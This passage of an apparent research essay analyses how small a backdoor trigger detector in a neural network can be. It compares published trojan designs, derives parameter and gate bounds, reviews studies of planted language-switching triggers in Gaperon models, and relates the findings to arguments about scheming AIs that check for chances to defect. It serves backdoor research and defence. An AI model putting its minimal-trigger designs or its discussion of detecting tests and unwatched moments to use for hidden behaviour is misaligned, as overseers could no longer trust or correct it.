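| PoTrojan, one neuron in VGG16 | One whole picture | 4,097 | 0 | Features from 14 layers, pulse function | Not reported |
| LoneNeuron, ten hosts | 32 binary digits | 33 | 0 | First-layer filters, digit extraction | 0.00 |
| DFBA, fully connected network (MNIST) | Patch of 16 pixels | 17 | 779 | Values of 16 weights | 0.98 |
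| Sparse Backdoor, ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10) | Faint change to the whole picture | 512 | 5,120 | Features from all earlier layers | 8.5 |
| HAMLOCK, one neuron in VGG-16 (ImageNet) | 3 × 3 patch | 28 and a circuit | probably 1 | Values of 27 weights | 2.3 |
| Checkerboard detector, VGG-11 (CIFAR-10) | 3 × 3 patch | 0 | 0 | Operations in the program code | Not measured separately |
| One word's vector, BERT | Rare word | 0 | 768 | Tokenizer and table lookup | 0.00 to 0.03 |
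| One neuron in Llama-3.2-1B | § at one place in the prompt | 4,096 | 6,144 | Features from earlier layers | 0.0 |

The detectors that work directly on pixels with their own parameters have between 17 and 1,242 of them for a single label.

A working detector gives only an upper limit on how small a detector can be. None of these researchers tried to find the smallest one. Qi and colleagues came closest, since they widened a path only when a narrow one had trouble learning the trigger. But training can miss weights that would have worked, so even the three-channel path that had trouble learning the photo filter may have been wide enough.

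### Seventeen numbers for one pattern

A hand calculation gives a much lower upper limit than TrojanNet's 361. One of the triggers that Tang and colleagues used is a 4 × 4 patch with 11 white pixels (value 1) and 5 black ones (value 0). A single threshold neuron can recognise it with a weight of +1 for each pixel that should be white, a weight of −1 for each pixel that should be black, and a bias of −10.5. The neuron fires when the weighted sum plus the bias is above zero.

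| Patch | Total | Fires? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 11 − 0 − 10.5 = 0.5 | Yes |
| One white pixel turned black | 10 − 0 − 10.5 = −0.5 | No |
| One black pixel turned white | 11 − 1 − 10.5 = −0.5 | No |
| All white | 11 − 5 − 10.5 = −4.5 | No |
| All black | 0 − 0 − 10.5 = −10.5 | No |

Each wrong pixel lowers the neuron's total by 1, so the neuron fires for exactly one of the 65,536 possible black-and-white patches. It has 16 weights and a bias, which makes 17 parameters in total.

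A single neuron with a separate weight for each pixel cannot recognize exactly this trigger with fewer parameters. If one of its weights were zero, the neuron would ignore that pixel. The neuron also needs its bias. Without one, the weights of the 11 white pixels would have to add up to more than zero, but the total would have to fall to zero or below when any one of those pixels turned black. Each weight would have to be at least as large as the sum of all 11, which is impossible when that sum is positive.

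Real pixels can also be grey. The neuron's total is 0.5 minus the sum of the pixels' deviations from the trigger, so it fires only if the deviations add up to less than 0.5. It still fires if all 16 pixels are off by 7 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, but not if they are off by 8. A printed trigger in front of a camera would rarely be that exact. The attacker could raise the bias to −9.5 to allow for one wrong pixel, but the neuron would then fire on 17 black-and-white patches instead of one.

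Unlike TrojanNet, this neuron has not been tested on patches from photographs. The best evidence that such a neuron would not fire without the trigger comes from DFBA, whose switches almost never fired on clean images. The two switches in fully connected networks also had 16 weights and a bias, though the weights differed in size. But those networks classified small pictures of handwritten digits and clothing, which are much simpler than photographs.

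The neuron also reads only one fixed place and recognises only one pattern. An attacker who wants several labels needs a neuron for each, at 17 parameters per label, while TrojanNet needs 352 + 9L for L labels. The two are equal when

17L = 352 + 9L, so L = 44.

With 44 labels, TrojanNet and a detector made of separate neurons both have 748 parameters. For the 43 traffic signs, the separate-neuron design would be slightly smaller, with 731 parameters to TrojanNet's 739. For the 1,000 labels of ImageNet, it would need 17,000, compared with TrojanNet's 9,352. TrojanNet is smaller there because its shared layers condense the 16 pixels into eight numbers, which saves eight weights per label.

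Tang and colleagues needed extra neurons to keep their module from firing on patches that were not triggers. With a separate neuron for each trigger, the neurons' thresholds do this. No two of these neurons can fire on the same patch, because any two of the triggers differ in at least two pixels, so no patch can be within 0.5 of both.

### Limits from gates and bits

To show that a detector cannot be smaller than some size, one has to rule out every smaller design. This is possible for circuits of logic gates with two inputs and one output each. Suppose a circuit has to recognise one exact pattern of k bits. Its answer depends on every bit, so each of the k input wires must lead into a gate. The output of every gate except the last must also lead into another gate. With g gates, that makes at least k + g − 1 connections, but g gates have only 2g inputs. Therefore

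k + g − 1 ≤ 2g, so g ≥ k − 1.

Detecting a black-and-white 4 × 4 pattern takes at least 15 gates. Fifteen are enough if the attacker can use any kind of two-input gate, because a chain of them can check the pixels one after another.

The earlier chip design that compared 72 bits of an image directly would need at least 71 gates to check for an exact match, about twice the size of HAMLOCK's whole one-neuron circuit.

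A required false firing rate sets a second limit. If a detector reads k random bits, and each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, every pattern has a probability of 2⁻ᵏ. The detector has to accept at least one pattern, so its false firing rate e cannot be lower than 2⁻ᵏ. It must therefore read at least

k ≥ log₂(1/e)

bits. By the first limit, it also needs at least one gate fewer than that.

| Highest acceptable false firing rate | Bits needed | Two-input gates needed |
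|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 9 |
| 1 in a million | 20 | 19 |
| 1 in a billion | 30 | 29 |

LoneNeuron's measured rates with 8 and 16 digits were close to this limit. A detector that tolerates errors needs more bits. A 16-pixel detector that allows one wrong pixel fires on 17 in 65,536 random patches. The trigger needs 21 pixels to bring the rate back to 1 in 65,536 or lower while still allowing one error.

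### Why photographs do not follow the formula

The second limit assumes random bits, but photographs are far from random. An all-white 16-pixel patch is common in pictures of snow or paper, while a patch of the same size that jumbles pure black and pure white is rare.

In the handwritten digit images that Gu and colleagues used, the corner where they placed the trigger is always dark before the trigger is added. A detector for an all-black 4 × 4 trigger in that corner would fire on every clean image, even though it checks 16 pixels. A neuron with one weight and one bias can detect their single bright pixel with a false firing rate of zero.

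An attacker who knows the data can always do at least as well as the formula by using the rarest pattern as the trigger. The probabilities of all 2ᵏ patterns add up to 1, so the rarest has a probability of at most 2⁻ᵏ. Random bits are the worst case for the attacker because all patterns are equally likely. The formula is therefore a lower limit for random bits, but not for photographs or text.

How often the 17-number neuron fires on random patches depends on what "random" means. If every pixel is black or white with equal probability, it fires on 1 in 65,536 patches. If each pixel can instead have any brightness with equal probability, the rate is 0.5¹⁶/16!, or about 7 in 10¹⁹, which is about twenty trillion times lower. Neither figure predicts the rate on photographs, which only a test can measure.

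### One number can hold a whole pattern

Parameter counts have no useful lower limit, because a single parameter can store many bits. Number the 16 pixels from x₁ to x₁₆ and calculate

v = x₁ + 2x₂ + 4x₃ + … + 32,768x₁₆.

Every black-and-white patch gives a different whole number v between 0 and 65,535, so a detector that fires when v equals a stored number θ recognises exactly one patch. The multipliers are the same for every trigger, so the attacker can write them into the program as constants. Only θ depends on the trigger, which leaves one parameter instead of 17. PoTrojan's threshold works in much the same way.

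A 32-bit floating-point number can exactly represent every whole number up to 2^24 (about 16.8 million), so one threshold of this kind could store a pattern of 24 pixels. With unlimited precision, it could store a pattern of any size.

Bits are a more reliable measure of a detector's size than the count of numbers it stores. Picking out one of 65,536 patches takes 16 bits, whether the detector stores them in one threshold or in the signs of 16 weights. At 32 bits per number, the 17-number neuron takes 544 bits of memory, 34 times as much as the pattern requires. The limit on gates still applies, because the output depends on all 16 pixels however the detector stores the pattern.

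### What training finds

These calculations show which small detectors are possible, but training may not find them. For a single neuron, the perceptron rule can find one. It adds the input to the neuron's weights, or subtracts it, each time the neuron makes a mistake, and a theorem limits the number of mistakes when a solution exists. For the 4 × 4 pattern, the limit is 8,585 if the weights all start at zero and training keeps presenting every black-and-white patch. No such guarantee exists for a large network, where training adjusts millions of weights at once and little in training favors a compact detector.

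The most detailed measurements of trained detectors come from Gaperon, a family of English and French language models. Its developers planted harmless triggers during training. When an English prompt ends with three particular Latin-sounding words, the model continues in French, and another three words make it continue in German.

In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter version. They recorded the output of each part of the model on triggered text. Then they replaced the trigger with noise, restored one recorded output at a time, and measured how much of the preference for French returned.

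The model detects the trigger in layers 3 to 7 of its 32, mainly through attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. No single head restored more than about 3% of the effect. The ten strongest together restored only 20% to 25%, so the detector uses more than ten heads.

Judging by the model's dimensions, each head has at least a million weights, so these ten have at least ten million. That count overstates the detector's size, because the heads also do other work and the trigger may use only a small part of each. Ten million weights is also far more than the task requires. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, as in Llama 3, the IDs of the trigger's nine tokens take up 153 bits, and an exact match needs at least 152 gates.

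Training did not produce an exact match either. Kulumba and colleagues tested the trigger's three words in every possible order. The trigger worked 98.9% of the time in the original order, at least 96% in four of the other five, and 69.8% when fully reversed. When they shuffled the nine tokens across the words, only 12% of prompts still led the model to prefer French. The model seems to recognise each word separately and then combine the results with little regard to order, probably because its training text never included the words in the wrong order and so it was never trained to reject them.

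The payload is more concentrated. The ordinary neurons in the last layer account for about 63% of the effect, and they also handle normal French. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, found similar reuse in Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Of the ten heads that mattered most for the trigger, three to six were also among the ten that mattered most for ordinary text in the same language, compared with almost none expected by chance.

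They conclude that triggers use existing language circuits instead of forming new ones. The evidence for this is stronger for the payload than for the detector. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the heads that stand out on both lists for French are in layers 27 and 30, but the model detects the trigger by about layer 8. Removing the shared heads also had no significant effect on French text in the two larger models, though it did affect German.

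### Reading the trigger and controlling the behaviour

A detector can be spread over many parts and still produce a signal that is easy to read. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state into many directions, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. They looked for features that responded to the trigger but not to ordinary text or translation requests.

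In layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, the best feature for the French trigger scored 0.946 on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. When triggered text made up about 1% of the autoencoder's training data instead of 0.02%, the best score was 1.000. A feature's direction in this model has 4,096 numbers, about as many as the detector in the edited Llama neuron. In both cases, earlier layers do most of the computation needed to recognize the trigger.

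Many features that respond to the trigger do not control what the model does. Antoun and colleagues found good detectors among the outputs of attention heads and ordinary neurons, but switching these features off rarely stopped the model from changing to French. Features in the residual stream, the running sum of the layers' outputs, had more influence. In the best case, switching off a group of them lowered the share of triggered prompts that continued in French by 79 percentage points. Counting every part that responds to the trigger would therefore overstate the size of the mechanism.

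In other backdoored models, the effect of a single attention head varies widely. In *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), disabling single heads in the key layers of Qwen2.5-7B lowered the attack success rate by 38% to 60%. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) studies a model that reasons in internal vectors instead of words. The largest effect of any one head in that model was 0.03, compared with 0.90 in an earlier study of an ordinary token-based backdoor. These figures measure how much the behaviour depends on one head, not the size of the trigger detector, because a large detector can also fail when one part is disabled.

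Sometimes training does not produce a reliable detector, even in models large enough to hold one. The training data for Apertus, another family of language models, included 50 conversations, each repeated twice, that were meant to make a trigger produce answers in German. Antoun and colleagues found in preliminary tests that the released models did not respond reliably to the trigger, and they suggest that there were too few examples.

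### Does hidden behaviour have to cost ability?

The size of detectors matters for an argument about AI systems that might hide their aims. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks whether a model might be a "schemer", which behaves well in training only as a strategy for gaining power later. He argues that a schemer may get less reward than other models because it has to use resources for reasoning about its strategy and "checking whether now is a good opportunity to defect", so training might favour models that do not scheme. Carlsmith calls these demands "speed costs" and considers them a key source of hope. The extra reasoning might also need parameters that the model could otherwise use for its task.

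The cases here show that a hidden behaviour need not make a network worse at its ordinary work, and Carlsmith does not claim that it must. Changing one word's vector leaves a classifier's output exactly the same on every text without that word. LoneNeuron left the accuracy of ten host networks unchanged. The added computing time can also be negligible. The 17-number neuron needs at most 16 multiplications per picture, compared with about 15 billion for VGG-16.

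Carlsmith reaches a similarly small figure for a different part of a schemer, the pointer to its goal. He imagines a model with 2⁵⁰ concepts, any of which could become its goal. Pointing to one of them takes about 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, that is 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. The 17-number neuron also uses roughly one parameter per bit, but a parameter can hold many more bits, so even 50 may be too high. He uses the figure to argue that a simpler goal would save a model almost no parameters. Pointing to an existing feature as a trigger should take similarly few.

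Recognising an opportunity to defect is much harder than recognising a patch or a rare word. The model would have to judge whether it is in a test, whether anyone is watching and what it could achieve, and it could not do so by matching a fixed pattern. The size of the detector depends largely on whether the model already makes these judgments for other reasons. If it does, the detector could be as small as the edited neuron in Llama, which relied on earlier layers to track the context. If it does not, the table offers little guidance. The closest case is the photo filter, where the larger loss of accuracy came from false firing. A schemer that often mistook a test for an opportunity would lose reward in the same way.

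The payloads differ even more. Outputting a fixed label requires no reasoning, and Gaperon's trigger relied on the model's existing ability to write French. A schemer has to plan, and a language model that plans in words needs extra time for every step. None of the experiments here measured that extra time, so they provide little evidence for or against Carlsmith's argument about speed.

Training also affects a trojan detector and a schemer's check differently. A ReLU detector that outputs exactly zero on all the training data gets no gradient, so without weight decay it can survive even if the network could put its parameters to better use. A schemer's check would influence the model's behaviour throughout training, because the model behaves well only after concluding that it should not defect yet. Training could therefore select against the check even if it reduced performance only slightly.
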